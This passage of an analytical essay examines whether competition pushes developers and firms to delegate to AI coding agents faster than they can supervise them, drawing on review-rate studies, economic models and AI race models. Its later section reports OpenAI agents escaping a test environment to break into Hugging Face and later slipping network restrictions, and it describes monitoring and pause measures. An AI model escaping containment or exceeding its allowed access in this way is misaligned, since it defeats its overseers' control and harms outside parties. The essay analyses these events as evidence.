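| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
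|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | 50% | 50% |

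The total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Of the original 100, about 39 received a comment from a human reviewer and 11 had no human review. Of the 310, about 65 received a comment and about 99 had no human review. People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review increased ninefold.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled, as one would expect if people had time for a fixed amount of careful review and approved the rest without it. Careful review also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from first commit to close. That rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company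 kept up by bypassing human reviewers, who weren't getting through work any faster.

This is good evidence that agents can produce more than people can supervise, but much weaker evidence about competition. The target applied to the whole engineering organisation, and the study doesn't describe any prize for beating a colleague. Reviewers also didn't give AI-written code less scrutiny. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

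### Why flat revert rates matter

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests than before. If lighter review had let more bad code through, the company should have had more reverts. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

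This is a problem for the claim, because over-delegation means too little checking, not just less. If a company nearly halves the share of changes that people comment on and failures don't increase, perhaps the missing comments weren't preventing much damage, or the automated reviewers caught the same mistakes. Someone who bore all the consequences might then have made the same choice.

A revert records only a mistake that somebody noticed and could easily undo. If a bug takes six months to surface, other code may depend on the faulty change by then, so developers are more likely to fix the change than revert it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the study had no data from the company's bug tracker to show whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

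Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look better than it is. Suppose a constant share of changes goes wrong, people revert the faulty ones three months later, and the number of pull requests grows by 10% a month. This month's reverts then undo changes from a month with a quarter fewer pull requests, so dividing them by this month's pull requests gives a rate that is a quarter too low.

The study's measures for individual developers have another weakness, which matters more for Ruth and Daniel. These measures count the reverts and fixes a developer writes, not those the developer's code makes necessary. If Ruth has to undo Daniel's change, the revert counts as hers. The company-wide revert rate avoids this problem, but it can't show whose code made the reverts necessary.

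He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, though slower harm remains possible. That seems right, especially since human review was still declining near the end of the period, which left little time for the consequences to appear.

### Defects and maintenance

Other evidence on defects is also fairly reassuring. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Sarkar's study of companies using Cursor found no significant rise in reversed changes over six months.

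But agents in the Python projects mostly did repetitive, well-defined work, where mistakes may be less likely. The comparison also covers only changes that somebody decided to merge. Agents may make more mistakes than people do, with reviewers catching the extra ones before the changes are merged. If so, removing the reviewers would let those mistakes through.

The research on maintenance that He and colleagues cite is less consistent. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that development sped up for a while in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, but the code became more complex in the long run. Popescu and colleagues found that developers later change agents' code more than other code. In a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, however, developers who took over code written with AI's help found it no harder to extend than code written without it.

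Xu and colleagues found that AI's extra output left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. This finding bears most directly on the claim that competition can push people to delegate faster than they can supervise, because it suggests that some of the extra work from delegation falls on people who didn't delegate. It doesn't show that the people who delegated were competing with anyone.

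### How many agent pull requests nobody reviews

Public projects on GitHub provide much larger samples, but studies of them seem to disagree widely about how often pull requests involving agents go unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 79% for merged pull requests that people had made with agents. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human work.

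Most of the disagreement comes from what each study counted:

| Study and sample | What counts as a review | Agent pull requests without one | Human pull requests without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | A comment from any person or program | 61% | – |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | A comment from any person or program | 29% | 35% |
| Gao and colleagues, merged, opened by a person | A comment or review from another person | 79% | 20% |
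| Gao and colleagues, opened by an agent's own account | A comment or review from any person | 1% | – |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, February 2026 | A review by any person, including the author | 12% | 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, merged, average project since May 2025 | Participation by someone other than the author | 75% | 52% |

The measured share of agents' work that goes unreviewed depends heavily on which projects are studied. Duma and colleagues looked at projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. The share was 29% in projects where their data included both human and agent pull requests, and 74% in the rest. Many projects in the second group may be run by one person, who has no colleague to ask for a review. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median project merged almost nothing without review, so a minority of projects accounts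 for most of the unreviewed work.

The 61% probably describes the first months in which people tried these agents, so quoting it as the present rate would be misleading. Duma's and Gao's teams both used AIDev, a collection of agent pull requests that runs to about the summer of 2025. Agarwal and colleagues' figure was also above 50% then.

The largest difference comes from how the studies treat the person who set the agent to work. Suppose Ruth asks an agent to fix a bug, comments on the result and merges it. If the agent opened the pull request from its own account, Gao and colleagues count Ruth as a reviewer. If Ruth opened it from her own account, they count it as unreviewed because nobody else took part, even though she did the same checking. This probably explains much of the gap between their 1% and 79% figures.

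Agarwal and colleagues count Ruth's own comments as a review in their 12% figure. In the average project over the whole period, 34.5% of merged agent pull requests had no human review and another 40.1% had comments only from the author. Together, about 75% had no review by a second person, which is close to Gao and colleagues' 79%, so the studies are much more consistent than they look. More agent work now shows some sign that a person examined it, but that person is often the one who asked for it.

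None of these figures measures how carefully anyone read the code. Duma and colleagues count an approval without comments as no review, even if the person read every line. Comments don't always assess the code, either. In the projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work.

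Skipping review also looks sensible in some cases. Among projects that merged agents' work unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of changes to tests had no review, compared with 25% of bug fixes. A mistake in a test usually does less immediate harm than a mistake in the product, though it can let later bugs through.

Some maintainers were stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests that the same maintainers had reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Of the rest, 12% of the agents' and 61% of the people's were merged anyway, and the people usually merged their own. In one project, a maintainer merged a code deletion under a human author's name, but the same deletion from a bot account was never approved.

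### Whether reviewers become more lenient

Each review of agent work could be getting lighter, even if more of that work gets reviewed. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. They made 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

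Approval of human pull requests fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient with everybody. The agents weren't sending smaller changes either. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were growing used to agents' work and inspecting it less, partly because they had more to review. The median time they took to review a pull request after it was opened rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

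Better code would produce much the same pattern, and the companies behind all four of the main agents updated them during the period. Yu and colleagues argue that the fall in comments is better explained by habituation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less if they found fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a measure of the code's quality, and without one the comments can't show which explanation is right.

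*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) tested a related prediction, that the wording of reviewers' comments would show less effort before their approvals increased. Approvals again rose with experience, but the wording didn't get worse as predicted. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. This suggests that at least some reviewers were putting more work into agents' code than into code written by people.

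The rising rate of review that Agarwal and colleagues report and the finding by Yu and colleagues could both be right, although Agarwal and colleagues present them as opposites. A project that used to merge agents' work unread may now ask someone to review it, and that person may look less closely after many reviews.

### Users who give agents less freedom than they could

Anthropic concludes in its February study of autonomy that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, which contradicts the claim. Experienced users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn runs from a user's instruction to the moment Claude stops.

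Anthropic's main evidence for unused capability is that most turns are short. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic calls the difference a "deployment overhang".

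The comparison is weaker than it sounds because METR's five hours is how long a person would need, and the agent may finish the same task much faster, as Anthropic points out. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised. If Daniel had to pay for every failure, he would probably give it shorter tasks or check on it more often.

Still, the typical user in early 2026 doesn't seem to have been racing to delegate as much as possible. If competition were pushing most people to delegate more than their agents could handle, one would expect longer turns and fewer interruptions. But the typical user may have no rivals, and the worry is about those who do. A user can also give an agent little freedom without checking its work. For example, a programmer can interrupt an agent every few minutes and still merge its code without reading it.

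People have since loosened the controls. By June, according to Anthropic, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. In August, automated checking became the default for many users, so a low rate of manual approval is now weaker evidence of what they would have chosen. It doesn't necessarily mean weaker supervision either, because the automated checker caught many more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

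Anthropic's study also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About half the actions were in software, and the rest were in fields such as customer service, sales and finance. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer.

People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The lower rate could be worrying if complex tasks go wrong more often, but approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical. Claude made all these estimates from single actions, without seeing the rest of the job. The 73% figure combines every field, so it can't show whether a bank supervises its agents more closely than a software company does.

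### The missing comparison

None of these studies recorded how much competition each person faced. The study by He and colleagues came closest to having the right data, because it could link developers' use of AI to their pull requests, reviews and job grades. To test the claim, researchers would also need to know who was in line for promotion, how many colleagues wanted the same promotion and what the manager considered when choosing.

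At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of reviewed pull requests that received a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Without a comparison group facing less competition, there is no way to tell how much of that fall was due to competition. A company that made promotion decisions at different times of year in different divisions could provide such a group. Researchers could compare developers approaching a decision, month by month, with developers in other divisions who used the same agents. Suppose those in contention went from commenting on 40% of the pull requests they reviewed to 20%, while the others went from 40% to 30%. The ten-point fall that both groups shared would come from something that affected everyone, such as better agents or longer queues. Only the remaining ten points could be due to competition for promotion.

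Even this comparison could mislead, because people close to promotion may be more ambitious or have harder work. A better test would be for a company to change its promotion rule in some divisions before others, much as the medical device company in Gong and colleagues' study changed its AI target branch by branch. For example, the company could replace a fixed number of promotions with promotion for everyone who meets a standard. The workload would have to stay the same, or the researchers would be measuring supervision capacity again.

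The claim is mainly about whether Daniel reads what his own agents wrote, which he can do without leaving a comment, so his reviews of other people's code would not be enough to test it. With the developers' consent to take part in a study of code quality, researchers could plant known bugs in some of the agents' work and count how many each developer fixed before asking to merge it. They would also need to trace real defects for at least a year to whoever delegated the work, even when someone else fixed them. If people in contention read less but caused no more damage, the contest would have saved them some unnecessary reading. If they caused more damage, and it outweighed what they saved by reading less, competition would have led them to over-delegate.

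## How competition between firms affects supervision

A firm has more ways to supervise agents than Daniel does. It can hire reviewers, buy automated checkers and insure itself against mistakes. It also bears costs that he doesn't, such as Ruth's pay for a day spent repairing his code. We might therefore expect firms to want more checking than their employees do.

But a firm can leave some of the harm with customers or strangers, and it decides what its employees compete for. A firm under pressure from a rival can pass that pressure on to its employees. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released a widely praised model, OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red", which means telling staff to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). So rivalry can change what people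 work on, though we can't tell from this episode how carefully they checked their work. A firm can also set an output target, as the company that He and colleagues studied did, and its managers may not notice if people meet the target by reading less.

### When a firm gains by skipping checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will increasingly find it profitable to use agents' work that nobody has verified. They line up all tasks by how hard they are to automate, from i = 0 to i = 1. Having AI do task i costs

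c_A(i) = i / K,

where K stands for computing power and the knowledge that AI can draw on. Verifying the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S,

where w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t(i) is how long the outcome would take to reveal itself. That might be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches, or years for an investment in a start-up. A firm automates a task if c_A is less than a person's wage, and verifies it if c_H is less than the most the firm will pay for verification.

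More computing power lowers the cost of automating tasks but not the cost of verifying the work. Suppose AI can do the easiest half of all tasks for less than a person's wage, and firms can afford to verify the easiest 40%. Firms then automate 10% of tasks without verifying them. If computing power doubles, AI can do every task for less than a person's wage, but firms can still afford to verify only 40%, so the unverified share grows to 60%.

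Mitchell and colleagues warn that experience may also decline as agents take over routine work. In the model, long-run experience is proportional to time spent on such work or on deliberate practice. If that time halves, experience eventually halves too, the cost of verifying doubles, and firms in this example can afford to verify only 20% of tasks. Catalini and colleagues cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that, in occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to others. This finding doesn't yet show that skill has declined. Competition could make the problem worse because a firm that trains a junior reviewer may lose her to a rival that didn't pay for the training.

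A firm will use an agent's work without checking it if the firm bears too little of the harm from errors. Suppose giving a task to an agent saves the firm $50. Errors do an average of $60 of harm per task, of which $20 falls on the firm and $40 on other people. A check costs $30 and catches every error. The firm gains an average of $30 per task without the check and $20 with it, so it skips the check, even though a $30 check would prevent $60 of harm.

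| | Firm's gain | Gain to someone who bore all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate without checking | $30 | −$10 |
| Delegate and check | $20 | $20 |

The firm over-delegates by skipping the check, and it would do so even with no competitors. Catalini and colleagues say that competitive pressure pushes firms towards unverified work, but this doesn't follow from their core model, which has no competing firms.

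Competition matters if the firm's owners have scruples. A monopolist that would rather not harm strangers can check everything and accept a gain of $20 a task. If a rival skips its checks and cuts its price by $25, the rival still gains $5 a task, while the careful firm would lose $5 a task by matching the price. The careful firm then has to drop its checks or lose its customers. This happens only if customers don't care whether the work is checked. If the $40 of harm falls on the customers themselves and they know it, they will want at least $40 off the price of unchecked work, which the careless firm can't afford.

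A firm may also be unaware of some of the unverified work. Catalini and colleagues mention Ethan Mollick's account of "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to raise their measured output and hide that use from their managers. A firm that wants to check agents' work more closely must first find out which work they did.

### Whether checking has to take human time

The growing gap depends on the assumption that human time limits verification, which is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check that software can perform, such as an automated test, as execution. Checks whose cost falls with more computing power therefore count as execution, and only those that still need people count as verification.

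The cost formula may also give too high a figure. It counts all the time until the outcome is known, because the person who approved the work is responsible for it until then. But Ruth may find a bug in ten minutes by reading the code, when customers would only run into it after six months. The formula accounts for this only through S, since an experienced reviewer can foresee results that others would have to wait for.

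Catalini and colleagues consider using AI to check AI, which becomes cheaper as computing power grows and so could close the gap between delegation and supervision. But they expect it to create false confidence, because the agent and the checker share blind spots. Their model represents this with a "correlation penalty" much greater than 1, which makes agents drift from what people want much faster when AI does the checking. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the size of this penalty, which they assume rather than estimate.

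Anthropic's tests of its own checker showed that shared blind spots are real. But the company's checker also caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did, which suggests that the penalty from shared blind spots isn't very large, at least for that kind of error. OpenAI also monitors its agents with automated systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and staff have 30 minutes to clear a flagged action or pause the work. If that percentage stays the same, monitoring will get cheaper at the same rate as running the agents.

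People still have to handle the alarms, which may increase with the number of agents, and judge whether the work is what a client wanted. The assumption about human time seems most plausible for that judgment, because nobody has written down what the right answer would look like.

### Automating too much without making errors

Firms can also over-automate for a reason unrelated to supervision. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which workers who lose their jobs spend less, so every firm in the industry loses sales.

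Suppose a firm replaces a worker earning $1,000 a week with AI that costs $300, saving $700. The worker makes up 30% of her lost income elsewhere and spends half her income on the industry's products, so the industry's weekly sales fall by $350. If the industry has ten equal firms, the firm that replaced her loses only $35 of those sales. Suppose also that the weekly cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $1,000 for the hardest. A monopolist would then replace 35% of its workers. Two competing firms would each replace 52.5%, and ten would each replace 66.5%, although all ten would earn more if they stopped at 35%.

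This is a clearer case of competition causing harm than Catalini and colleagues' because the problem disappears when there is only one firm. But it doesn't show that anyone supervises AI too little. In the basic model, AI produces exactly what the worker would have, so there are no errors to check for. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also propose a different remedy, a tax on each automated task, which would reduce automation but give firms no extra reason to check the tasks they still automated.

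### Races in which safety costs speed

Other models directly describe rivals who give up safety to go faster. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which several developers race to build a powerful AI. Each developer chooses once how much care to take, and more care slows that developer down.

In a simple case, each developer has a random capability between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. No developer gains anything if there is a disaster or a rival wins.

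If capabilities are public, a developer with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. At any higher safety level, the runner-up could overtake it by being less careful. A developer with a larger lead can therefore choose a higher safety level, but large leads are rarer when there are more rivals.

| Number of developers | Chance of avoiding disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own | Chance if everyone knows everyone's |
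|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |

Developers take less care overall here when they know how close the race is, because they drop most of their caution in close races and the extra care they take in lopsided ones doesn't make up for it. They take more care if they would also gain something from a rival's safe success.

In this model, nobody can observe a rival slowing down and respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh add that possibility in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). They begin with remarks at Davos in January 2026, when the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In their model, each of two firms keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop for good. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm wants to stop when that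 risk outweighs the proportional gain in profit from continuing.

In one of their numerical examples, firms stop when the risk is equivalent to a 26% chance of disaster per period if they split the market evenly whatever they do. If being ahead wins market share, they may continue until the risk reaches 55%. A firm whose rival never started would stop at about 35%, so a big lead makes a firm more cautious in this model too.

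These figures apply when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. If the news takes long enough to arrive, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to follow its example in time. But faster news doesn't always help. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If the news takes three periods to arrive on average, two willing firms may still both stop immediately. With an average delay of one period they never do, because the wait for proof that the other has stopped is short enough to tempt them both. With an average delay of half a period, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a quick response.

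Learning that a rival is close behind encourages recklessness, while learning promptly that the rival has stopped usually encourages restraint. Both models are theoretical, and they fit a few companies training very powerful AI better than two firms selling payroll software, because a bug in one firm's payroll program doesn't put its rival out of business and may well bring the rival customers.

### What pushes firms towards care

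In the $50 example, the firm profits from skipping the check because others bear $40 of the $60 harm. Reputation, audits, insurance and liability can each shift some of that $40 back to the firm. The firm starts checking once it bears more than $30 of the harm, so together they need to shift back just over a quarter of the $40.

Reputation gives firms a reason to supervise their agents if customers can tell who caused the harm. Customers may also ask for proof that a firm is careful before they buy. Many business customers already want an outside auditor's report on a software supplier's security controls. Such an audit can establish that a second person approved each change, but it is less likely to show whether that person read the change.

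Some evidence indicates that the difficulty of checking AI's work has held firms back from delegating to it. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely adopted AI products were ones whose output people could verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. This suggests that buyers avoided what they couldn't check, although these may just have been the things early AI did well.

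An insurer could charge firms more for unchecked work, but only if it could tell which work had not been checked. Catalini and colleagues think this would require standard reports of incidents and records of what agents did. Without them, insurance might weaken supervision, because a careless firm would pay the same premium as a careful one and have its losses covered.

### OpenAI's pauses and California's lawsuit

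In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among AI companies that progress might have to slow, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone." Within three weeks, OpenAI had partially slowed its own development.

That month, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its monitoring and security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused development over safety, and that its policy had committed it to pausing once a model reached that level of risk. The largest planned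 training runs stayed on hold after the two weeks, and OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost".

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that no firm can slow down unless its rivals do. Anthropic didn't follow, saying that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A written commitment may help a firm hold back, but the firm can also rewrite it. Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it softened that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), which gives no reason for the change.

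Work on OpenAI's products for customers continued throughout the August pause, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after the pause was announced. The episode shows that a leading firm will give up some training time while its rivals carry on, but not that it would give up its market position.

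On 20 September, an OpenAI research agent found a gap in the network restrictions around its training environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned that training run and paused all training and evaluation of its newest models, while ChatGPT kept working. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

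During this second pause, OpenAI also delayed a finished product, a more direct commercial sacrifice. Its head of safety systems told reporters that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. None of the models above includes the check that employees place on a firm when they object and might resign.

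OpenAI still seems to have wanted other firms to pause too. Earlier in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Fudenberg and Koh would expect this of a firm that prefers to stop only if others do. But the firms they describe stop for good, and a firm loses far less from an eleven-day pause.

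None of these accounts shows that competition caused the July break-in or the September escape. Both could have happened at a company that had no rivals but misjudged how well it had isolated its agents. To blame competition, one would need evidence that OpenAI considered stronger isolation and rejected it because it would take too long.

California is trying to make OpenAI pay for some of the harm. The state sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the suit succeeds, AI companies will have to bear more of the cost of the harm they do to outsiders, whatever their rivals do. But the suit came four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years, during which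 a firm may release many more models. OpenAI had already paused twice before the suit, so it can't have caused those pauses, though fear of being sued might have contributed.

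## Ways to make checking pay

Daniel's employer can influence whether he reads his agents' code by changing what it measures, what it pays for, how much work he may start or how long checking takes. These changes would affect him sooner than a judgment against OpenAI in a few years' time. Lawmakers and insurers can change how much of the harm falls on the employer.

### Counting errors before the prize

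In the model with two rivals, workers checked at least as much as the firm wanted when every error counted before the promotion decision, however large the prize. A firm can count more of the errors by waiting longer to decide, but good people may leave before then. It could instead decide every quarter and hold back part of each bonus for a year, reducing that part if bugs appear. Either way, someone has to trace each bug to whoever delegated the work, and staff have a reason to hide bugs or argue about whose they are.

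Audits show sooner whether a worker checked the output. Suppose skipping a check saves the worker time and effort worth 100, and the firm audits one finished task in ten. A worker who skips then faces a tenth of the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed 1,000 to make checking worthwhile. If auditors recognise only half of the skipped checks in the tasks they audit, it must exceed 2,000. Rivalry also raises the required penalty. If the saved time improves the worker's chance of promotion, and that improvement is worth 300, skipping is worth 400 in total. Even if auditors recognise every skipped check in the tasks they audit, the penalty must then exceed 4,000 at the same audit rate. With a penalty of 1,000, the firm must audit more than 40% of tasks.

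These figures assume that auditors can tell whether someone read the work. Suppose they can only look for errors, and find them in 10% of the unread tasks they audit and 2% of the read ones. Skipping the reading then raises the chance of a penalty by only 0.8 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 12,500. Few employers could take that much from anyone over one error, and careful workers would sometimes have to pay it too.

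Planting a known bug in each audited task would help. If reading catches four planted bugs in five, a penalty of just over 1,250 is enough. But the firm has to remove every planted bug before release, and staff may resent the trick. Audits also take time from people who can read code. If a proper reading takes 50 minutes, auditing one task in ten adds an average of five minutes per task.

### Changing what people are paid for

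Flatter prizes reduce the reward for rushing, but this helps less when errors count in the score. In the two-rival model, halving the middle prize raised the share of time spent on checking by 17 percentage points when errors never counted, but by only 5 when they all did. Flatter prizes may also discourage contestants from taking risks with unchecked work. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) cites a finding by Fang and colleagues that prizes weighted towards the top can lead contestants to take more risk with the quality of their work.

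Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper prizes because they work better when people can raise their scores only through skilled work, but they work badly if anyone can raise a score by starting another agent.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are steeper than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3. First place earns the same in both, and the gap above last place grows most. A firm could therefore follow their advice by lowering the prize for last place instead of raising the prize for first. That would also push people towards safe work, provided that careless work could put someone last before the company decided.

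Treating the lowest-ranked person harshly may discourage people from taking part, though. Qiu and colleagues conclude that an organiser should never reward the lowest-ranked contestant, but *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) finds that a prize for the bottom rank can help when people mind losses more than they enjoy gains. The prize encourages people to enter and makes losing less painful, but it weakens their incentive to work. This probably matters more for contests people can avoid than for a ranking that covers everyone on a team.

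A firm can also pay for quality without ranking anyone. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) models students who can delegate their essays to AI. In the model, a higher reward for essay quality discourages delegation, because students who are undecided about delegating would write a better essay than the AI. A higher reward wouldn't deter a student whose AI writes better than she does.

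In the model by Huang and colleagues, paying for checking can be cheaper than paying for success. One example is the worker from the earlier table with an efficiency of 0.5 and a checking ability of 0.3.

| What the employer pays this worker | Checking effort | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.49 | 6.3 |
| 1 for each success | 0.59 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 for each unit of checking effort | 0.75 | 6.6 |

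The bonus for success costs the employer more than it brings in, because the employer also pays it whenever the AI gets the task right unaided. But the same bonus helps with a different worker, who has an efficiency of 0.71 and is too bad at checking for it to be worth the effort. With the bonus, that worker does the task by hand, and the employer's payoff rises from 4.9 to 6.3. Stronger incentives can therefore raise or lower the employer's payoff, just as better AI can.

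A firm can pay for checking only if it can observe the checking. Some people in the image experiment faked effort to collect a bonus, and Daniel might do the same if he were paid for each comment.

### Holding a person responsible

Courts already punish lawyers who don't check what an AI wrote. When a brief cites a case that the AI invented, the other side has a strong reason to look for the mistake, and the judge knows who signed the brief. If personal responsibility were enough to make people check, it should work for lawyers.

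Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material held 712 cases in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Damien Charlotin, the legal researcher who maintains the database, listed 1,398 by early May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) put the total at 2,184 by 10 October.

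That is about five new cases a day both before and after May, so growth has at least stopped accelerating. Perhaps lawyers have become more careful, or the database can't take in cases any faster. The share of AI-assisted filings that contain an invented case would be a better measure, since the number of AI-assisted filings has probably grown.

Many of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Of the 50 newest cases in May, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Charlotin lists a sum of money for nine of those lawyers, with a median of $2,500.

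Fines of that size may be too small. Suppose checking a brief's citations takes $600 worth of a lawyer's time, one unchecked brief in twenty contains an invented case, and the court always notices. A lawyer who never checks would then pay an average of $125 per brief in $2,500 fines. The fine would have to exceed $12,000 to make checking worthwhile by itself, so most of the incentive to check has to come from embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension.

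Telling people to check hasn't been enough either. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that such filings have persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

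Making someone responsible for checking changes little if they have no time to do it. Ruth spends 200 minutes a day setting twenty tasks, which leaves her time to read five or six results properly. If the firm audits a tenth of her work, it will find one or two results she hasn't read on a typical day, whatever the penalty. She can avoid this only by refusing tasks. A firm that blames her for unread code has to let her refuse work, or hold the manager who asked for twenty tasks responsible for the errors.

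A Delaware judge seems to have considered how much time a lawyer had to check a brief. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third accepted responsibility for the brief's errors but said he had received it at the last minute. Other lawyers most often blamed an assistant, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*.

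A change in how lawyers charge could make this worse. A commentator in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) expects firms to start billing by the item as AI reduces the hours they can charge for. Lawyers would then earn nothing extra for an hour spent checking a brief, so they would be more tempted to accept the AI's first draft.

### Liability and insurance for firms

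The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316*, enacted in October 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still lets the defendant dispute causation and foreseeability or show that someone else was partly at fault. If a firm's agent deletes a customer's records, the firm can't defend itself by saying the agent acted autonomously, but the customer may still have to prove that the firm was careless. Firms therefore have a reason to keep evidence of their checks, though this is easier than checking well.

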